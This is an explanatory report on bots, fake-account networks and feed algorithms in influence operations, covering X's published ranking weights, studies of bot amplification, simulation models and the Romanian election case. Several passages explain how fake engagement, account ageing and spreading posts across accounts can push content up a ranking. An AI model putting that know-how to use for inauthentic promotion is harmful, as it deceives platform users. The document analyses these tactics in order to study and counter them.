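# Bots and Algorithmic Amplification in Information Warfare, and AI Tools That Help Users Judge What Is True

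## Basic terms: bots, feeds and influence operations

Information warfare is the use of information, true or false, to weaken an opponent or win over an audience. On social media, much of it involves getting messages seen by more people. Governments, hired firms and political groups post messages from accounts under false names, then use more such accounts to like and repeat those messages, so that a few people look like a crowd. Platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X use software to choose what each user sees, and this software tends to favor posts that already look popular, so fake likes and reposts can help a message reach more real users.

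Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, answer questions and, with tools, search the web. A single operator trying to deceive people can use an LLM to write thousands of differently worded posts. A reader can also ask one whether a post is true, and some researchers and companies want to build that kind of help into the places where people read. Whether this is a good response to deception depends on a few distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "bots" and "fake news".

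### False messages and hidden senders

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that also includes honest mistakes. The European Commission, however, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm, and counts falsehoods spread for economic or political gain as disinformation. Under either usage, the label depends on the sender's intent, which outsiders can rarely prove. Bentzen (2024) explains in *Online information manipulation and information integrity*, written for the European Parliament, that this is partly why EU institutions have moved from judging content towards judging behaviour. Since 2021 the EU's diplomatic service has used the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for manipulative, coordinated conduct by states, other groups and their proxies, whether or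 not the content is false.

In this report, an influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. It can consist largely of true statements. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) describes a campaign against American data centres, traced to China by OpenAI, in which the operators posted AI-made comic strips next to links to legitimate news stories. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes another network, which Meta attributed to an organisation linked to the Russian state, that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian envoy. A tool that checks claims might find nothing wrong with those articles, because the deception was about who was recommending them.

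### Kinds of account

A fake account misrepresents who runs it. Someone in St Petersburg who types every word personally, as "Ashley from Ohio", has a fake account.

A bot is an account whose posting, liking or following is done wholly or mostly by software. Researchers have not agreed on how much automation makes an account a bot. *Exploring social bots* (2024) describes the difficulty of setting a threshold when many accounts are partly automated, and reports that some researchers count only programs that imitate people, while others count any account that software controls. Many bots are useful. Some publish earthquake warnings in Japan (*Health Misinformation in Social Networks*, 2024), and others gather news or handle customer service (*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, 2026). In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng (2025) reports a study of more than 200 million users across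 seven world events, in which about 20% of the accounts were bots. That figure is an estimate of how many accounts were automated, not how many were deceptive, and Ng stresses that whether a bot is good or bad depends on how it is used.

A human-run troll account is a fake account operated by a person, who is often paid. Software can repost many more items in a short time, but a person handles arguments better. Mixed accounts, or "cyborgs", switch between manual and automated posting. An AI agent (an LLM connected to software so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision) could take over much of the human's work.

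Mixed accounts are not necessarily fake. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 3.1 million Twitter users which found that cyborg accounts typically belong to real activists and public figures who automate some of their posting. The paper focuses on a different practice, which it calls "cyborg propaganda". An AI system writes posts to match the style of each of thousands of supporters, and a campaign app sends them the posts to publish under their real names. The accounts are genuine, but the audience cannot see that one office produced all the posts. The paper cites LogiVote, a commercial product of this kind with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

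Telling people from software is hard and often irrelevant, so researchers have recently looked for suspicious coordination among accounts instead. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes this shift. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. The company acts against these networks because of their deception and coordination, regardless of what they post or whether their operators are foreign or domestic.

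Meta has changed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior several times. An earlier version in the change log of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version drops that condition and reserves the term for "adversarial threat actors" running particularly sophisticated operations. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, conclude that the definition has narrowed on the whole, so some activity that once broke the rule can now stay up. They also find it unclear at what point coordination, which can be as simple as volunteers agreeing to post at noon, becomes inauthentic.

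### Feeds, engagement and amplification

A feed algorithm is the system that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Today's feeds also recommend posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and they rely heavily on engagement, which means actions such as liking, replying to or reposting a post, or watching a video to the end.

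Amplification is anything that gives a message more reach than it would otherwise have. A hundred fake likes can amplify a post, and so can a feed algorithm that recommends it to a million people. The operator controls the fake likes, but the platform controls the algorithm, so the operator can only try to manipulate it or hope it recommends the post.

### One false claim, from first post to a stranger's feed

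In an invented example, the mayor of the city of Marlow Bay is running for re-election. A firm working secretly for the challenger decides to spread a false claim that the city's tap water failed a lead test in March and that the mayor's office hid the result.

The firm has prepared for months. It runs a page named Marlow Bay Today, which has so far posted weather, football scores and real council news, and it has bought a hundred older accounts from a dealer. Russian operators did something similar before Hungary's 2026 election. Meta found that they had created Pages months ahead, posted legitimate news on them and renamed them just before the campaign began.

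At seven on a Monday morning, the page posts the claim with an AI-generated picture of a laboratory report. By ten past seven, 80 of the bought accounts have liked the post and 30 have replied. Software writes most of the replies ("my son has had stomach aches for weeks"), and two employees write the ones that need local knowledge. In a real case, an Israel-based network that Meta removed in 2026 kept clusters of automated accounts whose AI-written comments made its main accounts look busy. The network's operators called this tactic "Mother-Child".

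The burst of activity lifts the post in the ranking, and a few hundred real residents see it. Some reply because it frightens them. Others reply that it is nonsense, which also counts as engagement. At noon Dana, a school bus driver whom nobody has paid to spread it, reposts it with "is this true??", and her friends repost it from her. That evening the platform recommends it to Omar, who doesn't follow the page, Dana or any of the hundred bought accounts. He sees a claim about his own tap with 2,100 likes, 80 of them fake.

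The firm spread disinformation, while Dana spread only misinformation, because she passed on the same words in good faith. By the afternoon, the story would have kept spreading even if the firm had deleted all hundred accounts.

Making a false message, getting it seen and getting it believed are three separate things, though people often confuse them. The firm had made its message by seven o'clock, but getting it seen took the rest of the day and needed both the feed algorithm and Dana. Nothing so far shows that Omar believes it. He may scroll on, or ring his cousin at the waterworks.

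Most real influence operations seem to attract little engagement. In 2022 Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or about 84%, received no likes. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls these figures from her time at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that analysed such networks, and concludes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." One of the tweets did receive 31,303 engagements, so a network can still produce a popular post when most of its posts are ignored.

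DiResta was writing about a case in August 2026, when X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that only about 200 of them had posted about data centres, and a Clemson University researcher who reconstructed part of the activity found that it had almost no audience. The figure of 200,000 measures the size of the bot farm, so we can infer little from it about how many people saw the posts and nothing about how many changed their minds.

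### Where an AI tool could step in

In Marlow Bay an AI tool could have stepped in on the account, on the post, or when a reader asked.

A tool that works on the account would examine Marlow Bay Today and its commenters for signs that they are not what they seem. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes an early public example, a website that used more than a thousand features to score how closely a Twitter account resembled known bots. When the paper was written, the site had answered over a million requests since May 2014. Such a tool needs no information about lead in water. It can flag the accounts before Dana sees the post, but it would flag the same accounts if the story were true. Once Dana and her friends are spreading the story, the tool can't flag the accounts responsible, because they belong to real people.

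A tool that works on the post would attach a label or an explanation to the claim itself, and Omar would see it no matter who had shared the story. X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, also works on the post. This kind of tool does need the facts, in this case whether there was a test in March and what it found. On the Monday morning, it might be that nobody has published them yet.

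Or Omar pastes the claim into a chatbot, where he can ask follow-up questions about who tests the water and where the results are. This helps only people who doubt the claim enough to ask, and in this case the help comes about twelve hours after the first post.

### Who runs such operations

States are the best-documented operators. Meta has reported publicly on covert influence networks since 2017. According to its August 2026 report, the networks it had removed by then came from 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). They targeted at least 135 countries, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France. The order of origin was the same in Meta's earlier count through 2024, reported by Social Media Today (Russia 39, Iran 31, China 11). Some removals start with a tip from a government. For example, Meta took down thousands of accounts that Taiwan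 had flagged while looking into Chinese influence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*.

These totals are a useful rough guide, but they cover only what Meta found on its own services and chose to class as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Each network also counts once, whatever its size. The Israel-based network had 1,044 Instagram accounts, followed by about 248,000 accounts. A Russian network built around an invented think tank had only 24 accounts and Pages, with about 200 followers on each of Facebook and Instagram. A network's country of origin may also differ from its client's. Meta lists one 2026 network under France and Spain, although it believes the freelancers involved were probably working for Russian individuals.

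Hired firms make it even harder to tell who is behind an operation. Meta thinks the Israel-based network served several clients at once, with partisan content aimed at Togo and Gabon and anti-immigrant content aimed at France, Britain and Australia. The people behind the data-centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as customers, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Domestic groups also run influence operations. DiResta's team studied operations by political parties, and Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers a Pakistani network aimed at Pakistanis.

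Some operators just want money. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-made posts to attract reactions and then picked out targets for gift-card fraud. It also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was ageing for later use. Political content can also be used to make money. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* quotes a researcher on Facebook pages full of AI-generated images against data centres, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist only to earn money. To a reader, such a page could look much like one run by a foreign government.

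There are four main views on what to do about all this, and some people hold more than one. The first is that amplification is a serious weapon, the second that the threat is overstated, the third that users should have AI help in judging what they read, and the fourth that it would be better to change the platforms. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone can still recognise fake accounts, how accurately AI checks claims, whether people judge better with its help, and what would justify trusting it.

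## The view that fake accounts and feed algorithms create false popularity

Anyone can post a false claim, but most posts reach almost nobody. Some researchers therefore think information warfare depends mainly on reach. An operator who can make a message look popular doesn't need to write a cleverer one than everyone else. Filippo Menczer and Emilio Ferrara, computer scientists who have long studied bots, hold versions of this view, as does Renée DiResta.

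On this view, people use popularity as a shortcut for judging posts because a feed shows them a few dozen out of thousands and they have no time to check them. The shortcut usually works. If forty neighbours say the bridge is closed, it probably is. But it fails when one person controls forty accounts that seem to belong to different people, and online a reader can seldom tell. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, point out that accepting a claim because several sources repeat it is risky, since those sources may be neither genuine nor independent.

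Feed algorithms rely on much the same shortcut, so a fake crowd can influence both the readers who see the numbers and the ranking that determines how many people see the post. Real people may then spread the post further themselves, as Dana did in Marlow Bay. *Detecting FIMI* summarises Ferrara's research on bots that promote the same content together, hijack trending topics and fake grassroots movements, which researchers call astroturfing.

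DiResta puts less weight on bots. Her book *Invisible Rulers* (2024) is about how influencers, algorithms and crowds of real users reinforce one another, with fake accounts often playing only a supporting role. She has also warned that a large network may have no audience. So someone can believe that information warfare gets its power from reach and still doubt that most bot farms reach anyone.

The argument also holds that fake popularity does harm even when it persuades no one. A feed has limited room, so every post that gets in on fake popularity displaces another. Lou and colleagues conclude that bots can suppress human speech this way, and that giving bots unlimited free-speech rights would therefore be self-defeating. This displacement happens whether the bots' messages are true or false, and a later correction doesn't undo it.

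This view depends on feeds responding to fake engagement and on real people passing on messages from fake accounts. Whether those messages change anyone's mind is a separate dispute.

### How a feed ranks posts

X is the easiest platform to examine because it publishes much of its code. In its "For You" feed, as X describes it, an AI model predicts for each candidate post how likely a particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

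score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Early releases left out the weights, but on 13 August 2026 X published them, along with the code it uses to train and run the model. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20. Clicking "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

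The weights apply to the predicted probabilities that a user will like or report a post, not to counts of likes and reports. X added a note explaining this the next day, after some people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a user is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so the weight on reports has to be large for them to matter.

Suppose Omar, in Marlow Bay, uses a platform with these weights. His feed has room for one more post, either a timetable notice from the bus company, which he follows, or the false claim about lead in the water, from a page he doesn't follow. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it. The probabilities here are invented.

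| | Weight | Bus notice | False post before the fake replies | False post after the fake replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Omar likes it | 0.5 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that he reposts it | 1 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that he replies | 5 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Sum | | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Final score | | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.135 |

After the fake replies, Omar gets the false post instead of the bus notice, although the post itself has not changed. If the model predicted a one-in-2,000 chance that Omar would report the false post, the post's sum would drop by 0.117 and he would get the bus notice again.

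The example assumes its most important step, the rise from 1% to 3%. Fake replies raise the score only if they lead the model to predict replies from people like Omar, because the software doesn't count them directly. According to Antipov, comments in X's code indicate that a reaction mostly affects what the platform recommends to people who behave similarly. A hundred bought accounts that only like each other's posts might therefore do little to change what Omar sees, while accounts that have spent months following the local football club might do more. That would be a reason to prepare accounts early.

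Plain counts also seem to matter in some places. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each code release with the help of an AI model, lists several in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post from around the start of December 2026. He reports that a post's first and 32nd likes each open another way for it to reach strangers. Someone who owns a hundred accounts could easily supply those likes. Mick also reports that, for accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, early likes help decide which new post the system tries out at about the sixteenth place in strangers' feeds.

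Other rules might also help an operator with many accounts, though X presumably wrote them for good reasons. When several posts by one author compete for a place in a feed, the software reduces the score of each later one, to as little as a quarter of its original value. An operator who spreads ten posts across ten accounts avoids this penalty. X also boosts little-known authors, and a newly activated fake account looks like one.

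X also has defences. It can keep posts that it labels as spam out of recommendations to strangers while leaving them visible to the author's followers. Mick describes other labels for very fast replies, "llm slop" and posts that fish for replies. The last of these is supposed to remove all the points a post gets for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is in force but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

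The weights also keep changing. By Mick's reading, a like had gone up to 0.708 and "Not interested" had reached −55.72. In 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth five reposts, so buying replies was probably better value in 2023.

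The code supports a modest version of the claim. It contains several ways for fake engagement to raise a post's ranking, and several obstacles. How often fake engagement could succeed depends on the trained model and X's spam filters, and can't be determined from the weights or the formula.

### What engagement ranking favours without any bots

Operators also benefit if the ranking algorithm already favours the kind of content they post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023 by comparing the posts that the algorithm chose for 806 users with the posts the same users would have seen in a newest-first feed.

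Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they didn't prefer its political tweets.

Similarly, a more recent study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it, according to press coverage quoted in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort.

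The differences in Milli's study are moderate, and plenty of true news also makes people angry. But the result helps explain why an operator of fake accounts would rather write about poisoned tap water than about something mundane. A post that makes real people furious needs fewer fake replies, because real people soon reply to it themselves.

### Bots and unreliable news in 2016

The best-known evidence that bots get real people to share content comes from the 2016 American presidential election. This evidence is now dated, since Twitter has changed its name, its owner and how it ranks posts, and the bots of 2016 couldn't hold a conversation.

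Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, collected every public tweet that linked to any of 120 websites that news and fact-checking organisations had listed as unreliable. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they gathered 13.6 million tweets linking to 389,569 articles. They didn't check each article, but in a random sample they could verify fewer than 15%. They classified an account as a bot if it scored above 0.5 on Botometer, the successor to the BotOrNot website.

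In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, 6% were bots by this measure, and they had posted 31% of the tweets. On average, a bot posted about seven times as many tweets as a human. Among the most active accounts, a third were bots. These numbers depend on how well Botometer recognises bots, which have since become harder to recognise.

Shao and colleagues found that, for the 1,000 most widely shared articles, bots were especially common in the first few seconds after a link appeared. They conjecture that this early activity showed the articles to more people and so helped them spread. That is plausible, and someone trying to exploit a ranking system that rewards early likes would do the same. But software is also fast, so a website that automatically tweets its own articles will always be first, whether or not its tweets help the articles spread.

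Bots also targeted well-known people. Compared with other accounts, those with the highest bot scores tended to mention or reply to users with more followers. One account mentioned @realDonaldTrump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false story about millions of illegal votes. Presumably, the goal is to get the famous person to share the link. The researchers found no sign that bots claimed to live in swing states more often than elsewhere.

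Humans did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots about as much as each other. This is perhaps the study's most useful finding for the view that information warfare works through reach, since it suggests that people didn't notice or didn't care who had posted a link.

### Did the bots cause the sharing?

Articles with more bot tweets also had more human tweets, and the human tweets rose faster. Lou and colleagues write this as V_h = V_b^η, where V_b is the number of posts about an article by likely bots and V_h is the number by likely humans. If η (eta) is 1, articles with twice as many bot posts have twice as many human posts. If η is more than 1, they have more than twice as many human posts.

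If η is 1.2, an article with 100 bot posts would have about 251 human posts, and one with 200 bot posts would have about 577. Twice as many bot posts go with about 2.3 times as many human posts, because 2 to the power of 1.2 is about 2.3. In the 2016 data, human posts increased more than proportionally with bot posts for unreliable articles, and proportionally for articles by fact-checkers.

This pattern has at least three possible explanations. Each additional bot post may bring in more than one human. Bots may also chase stories that are already taking off, which is easy to program. Or something else, such as a scandal on television, may increase both bot and human activity.

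The comparison with fact-checks doesn't rule this out. It shows that the bots treated the two kinds of article differently, but that may be because few people build bots to promote fact-checks.

Shao and colleagues also found that the bots' share of the tweets shrank as an unreliable article became more popular. This is not a separate finding, since the bots' share has to fall if human posts grow faster. It fits the idea that bots start the spread of an article and humans continue it, but it fits equally well with articles becoming popular for reasons unrelated to the bots.

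Lou and colleagues' method of estimating η in their own simulations is a further problem. They divide the logarithm of V_h by the logarithm of V_b, which gives a result above 1 whenever humans post more than bots, even if the two always rise in strict proportion. For example, if humans post three times as much as bots, 100 bot posts would give an η of about 1.24. An estimate above 1 from this method is therefore weak evidence of amplification.

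In another test, Shao and colleagues deleted accounts from a map of who had retweeted whom and measured how much sharing was left. Deleting the most influential accounts, which were mostly human, had the largest effect. Deleting the accounts most likely to be bots was second most effective at reducing the number of unreliable articles in circulation. The test assumes that nobody who retweeted a bot would have found the article another way, but some surely would have.

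Finding out what the bots caused would require giving bot support to randomly chosen stories, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Doing that with harmful falsehoods on a whole social network would be unethical, so Menczer's group built a simulation.

### A simulated network full of bots

The model in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* has 10,000 simulated humans and 1,000 bots. Every message has a quality between 0 and 1, which stands for traits such as accuracy or originality. It also has an appeal, which determines how likely people are to share it. Quality and appeal are equal in messages by humans, but messages by bots always have a quality of 0 and can still be as appealing as any other.

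At each step of the simulation, the software picks an account, which either posts something new or reshares a message from its feed. The chance that it posts something new is μ (mu), which Lou and colleagues call the information load and normally set at 0.75. When an account reshares, its chance of picking a given message is proportional to that message's appeal. If a feed held a bot's message with an appeal of 0.6 and two human messages with an appeal of 0.3 each, the account would pick the bot's message half the time.

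Each feed holds only the 15 most recent messages, and the oldest drops out when a new one arrives. The bots do damage because each of their messages takes a place that a better one might have had, and each reshare carries the bot's message into more feeds.

Two other settings describe the attack. Infiltration, written γ (gamma), is the chance that any one human follows any one bot. Deception, written φ (phi), gives the bots' messages extra appeal. Lou and colleagues ran the model with many values of both and measured the average quality of the messages in people's feeds.

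Infiltration caused most of the harm. Quality fell abruptly once γ reached about 1%, which Lou and colleagues describe as bots getting "as little as 1%" of humans to follow them. Beyond that point, it hardly mattered how deceptive the messages were. Good posts also no longer spread further than poor ones.

The γ of 1% applies to each bot separately, so with 1,000 bots, each human follows about ten of them. Each human in this model follows only three other humans, so at the supposed danger point about three-quarters of the accounts that a typical person follows are bots. A collapse in quality is unsurprising under those conditions. The finding doesn't mean that a platform is in trouble once 1% of its users follow a fake account.

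The deception setting, φ, is also flawed because raising it makes human messages less appealing as well as making bot messages more appealing. In the model, a human message's quality equals its appeal, so raising φ lowers the quality of human messages. Even without bots, their average quality is about 0.33 when φ is 1 and about 0.08 when φ is 10. Part of the model's estimate of the harm from deception therefore comes from this choice.

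Shao and colleagues had found bots targeting users with many followers. In the model, this tactic helped the bots a little when infiltration was low. The most surprising result is that above 1% infiltration, bots did more damage by gaining followers at random. An influential user's feed holds only 15 posts, so once those are all low-quality, more bots add nothing, while the ordinary users the bots ignored keep fairly clean feeds.

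This result depends on the operator wanting to lower the average quality of everyone's feed. Many operators have a much narrower goal. An operator who wants one candidate or television host to repeat a false story has no reason to care about the average.

### The revised model

The group later rebuilt the model and retitled the paper *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023). They replaced the invented human network with 10,006 real Twitter accounts and the links between them. Each account followed about 180 others. The group then added 500 fake accounts and made resharing depend on how recent a message was and how many of a user's friends had shared it, as well as on its appeal.

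They also corrected the deception setting, φ. It is now the chance that a fake account's message is irresistible, and changing it does not affect the quality of what real people write.

Infiltration is still the most harmful tactic. When each real user has a 10% chance (γ) of following each fake account, average quality falls to less than half of what it would be with no fake accounts. This γ is ten times the value at which the sudden collapse occurred in the first version. It is also far more realistic, because a user would follow about 50 fake accounts and 180 real ones, so roughly a fifth would be fake.

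Truong and colleagues also tested flooding, in which fake accounts post or inflate their numbers so much that their messages get many times the exposure of ordinary ones. Quality fell below 70% of its normal level when fake messages got 32 times the normal exposure, even with infiltration at only 1%. Making every fake message irresistible reduced quality to about 70%, and using all three tactics at full strength reduced it to 30%.

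Oddly, targeting influential users was again less harmful on average than spreading out. The same was true of targeting conservatives, liberals or people who often share misinformation. In each case, the targeted group fared worse and everyone else fared better.

In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, an article for the public in Kiowa County Press, the group says that the model has the key ingredients of platforms such as Instagram, X and Bluesky. It has several, but it leaves out others that matter a great deal here. Nobody in the model unfollows a fake account, the platform never removes one, and all the real users behave alike. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it omits search and the secret details of each platform's ranking.

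The revised model gives good reason to think that infiltration would be dangerous if it happened, but it can't measure how often it happens. Fifty fake accounts is a lot for one person to follow, and the networks that platforms have removed often struggled to attract any followers. Operators whose fake accounts do find an audience tend to put more effort into attracting it.

### A network that sold comments

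The Israel-based network behind the "Mother-Child" tactic recently sold the kind of false popularity that Menczer's group worries about. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists. The operators connected their automated commenters to a commercial AI service so that each comment fitted the post it appeared under. Meta says the purpose was to increase reach.

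Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the network set up brands that attacked candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of France. A small cluster of its bots targeted the New York mayoral campaign by posting in local Facebook groups. The network also ran anti-government messages in Iran and Angola. It spent only about $100 on advertising in total.

The operators spent little on advertising, which suggests they expected fake comments to provide the promotion that others buy from platforms. Another network in the same report, run from France and Spain, spent about $21,400 on adverts. It first ran harmless patriotic adverts to build a real audience, then slipped political posts into the same people's feeds. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages.

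The "Mother-Child" network had a large Instagram following for an influence operation, but Meta doesn't say how many of the followers were real people, or how many more people saw a post because of the comments beneath it. So the case shows that clients will pay for this tactic and that AI makes it cheap, but it is much less clear whether the results were worth what the clients paid.

### Romania's annulled election

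The case with the highest stakes so far was Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, came first in the opening round with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the campaign. Two days later, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

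Georgescu was popular on TikTok, and influencers took money for videos that ended up helping him, without labelling them as political advertising. The court cited the opaque use of digital technology and undeclared funding. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing, which was hard to reconcile with a campaign on that scale.

Other claims relied mainly on the intelligence services' own statements. The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user who gave $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. They compared the campaign to Russian operations in other countries but contained no public proof that Russia had run this one, and Russia denied it. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general also accused Russia of involvement, but this was an allegation, not a court finding.

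Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign won. The coordinated accounts may have manipulated TikTok's ranking to spread Georgescu's videos, or the videos may have spread because many Romanians were fed up with the established parties and liked what they heard. Both probably happened, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone.

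In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced money for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate in the race. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters under their videos named Georgescu. If the report is right, a rival party paid for part of his false popularity, apparently by accident.

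## The view that the threat is overstated, and the experiments that test it

As in Romania, researchers can rarely say how many votes an influence operation won. Some think people have been too quick to assume that these operations win many. They accept that governments run fake accounts and that many falsehoods circulate, but they think most people see little of this material, and that those who see a lot of it mostly agreed with it already.

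Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) set out this view in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*. They reject the popular beliefs that the average person sees a lot of false or extreme content, that algorithms are the main reason people see it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. Their subject is broader than influence operations, since it includes falsehoods that people spread sincerely. Other researchers disagree strongly. A commentary in *Nature*, as described by *Scientific American*, calls online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

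### How much of it people see

Facebook estimated that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. News reports widely repeated that number, but Budak and colleagues point out that far fewer mentioned that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, or one item in 25,000. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 200 items a day would see one about every four months.

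Other alarming numbers also look small when compared with everything people view. In 2020 a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden got more than 17 million views across several platforms. But the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 got 776 million views on Facebook alone, which was only 0.04% of what Americans viewed there that quarter. Around the 2016 election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. If television is included, fake news sites made up about 0.1% of what Americans watched and read.

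These estimates are rough because most of them classify whole websites, which counts true stories on unreliable sites as misinformation and misses false stories on reliable ones. They also come mainly from the United States and Western Europe, and Budak and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse elsewhere.

Averages also don't show who sees the material. The best evidence on this for a covert campaign is in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. This let them compare each person's opinions before and after the campaign and count the Russian posts that person could have seen in between.

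One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the election, respondents' timelines contained an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media, though the typical respondent's timeline contained no Russian posts.

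Most of these posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and by election day such retweets accounted for 75–80% of the exposure. This fits the opposing view better, since real users did pass on the operators' messages, as the theory of amplification predicts. But they passed them on mainly to a small and sympathetic audience.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed their views more. They looked at eight policy issues, general ideology, how far apart people thought the candidates were, and how people voted. They found no meaningful relationship. They estimated that the posts had lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

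Even the top of that range, 0.78 points, would probably not have changed the result in Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points in the whole electorate. If all of those votes came from Clinton, the margin would move by twice that, or about a third of a point. Clinton would also have needed to win at least one other state that she lost by more than a third of a point.

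The study was observational, so other differences between people who saw Russian posts and people who didn't could have hidden an effect. About 15 people, 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure, so the results depend heavily on them. The study also covers only Twitter, so it doesn't show whether the Russian campaign on Facebook worked or what effect the leak of hacked Democratic emails had.

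### Whether bots or people spread false news

Sceptics also argue that bots get too much of the blame. Their best-known evidence comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). *The spread of true and false news online* traced how stories rated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. It covered about 126,000 "cascades", each made up of one original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that followed it, spread by about three million people.

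False stories travelled further and faster than true ones. They were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The accounts spreading falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so follower counts can't explain the difference.

To test whether bots caused false news to spread further than the truth, Vosoughi and colleagues removed every account that bot-detection software flagged. False news still spread further. They got the same result when they removed whole cascades that bots had started, and when they used different detection software. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally. They concluded that false news spreads more than the truth because people are more likely to share it, perhaps because it is more novel.

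Fact-checkers don't choose stories at random, so the researchers also had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had looked at, and the pattern was nearly identical.

The study is convincing on why false news spreads more than true news, but less useful for judging how much bots matter. Suppose a true story gets 100 retweets without bots and a false one gets 170, and that bots add 20% to each, bringing them to 120 and 204. The false story still has 70% more retweets than the true one, so bots haven't changed the gap in percentage terms. But they have given the false story 34 more retweets, which benefits its operator even if bots help other people's true stories just as much.

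Twitter also introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, so most of the data come from before bots could manipulate it. Menczer, whose group built the infiltration model, was not involved in the study and cautioned against underestimating bots, according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018).

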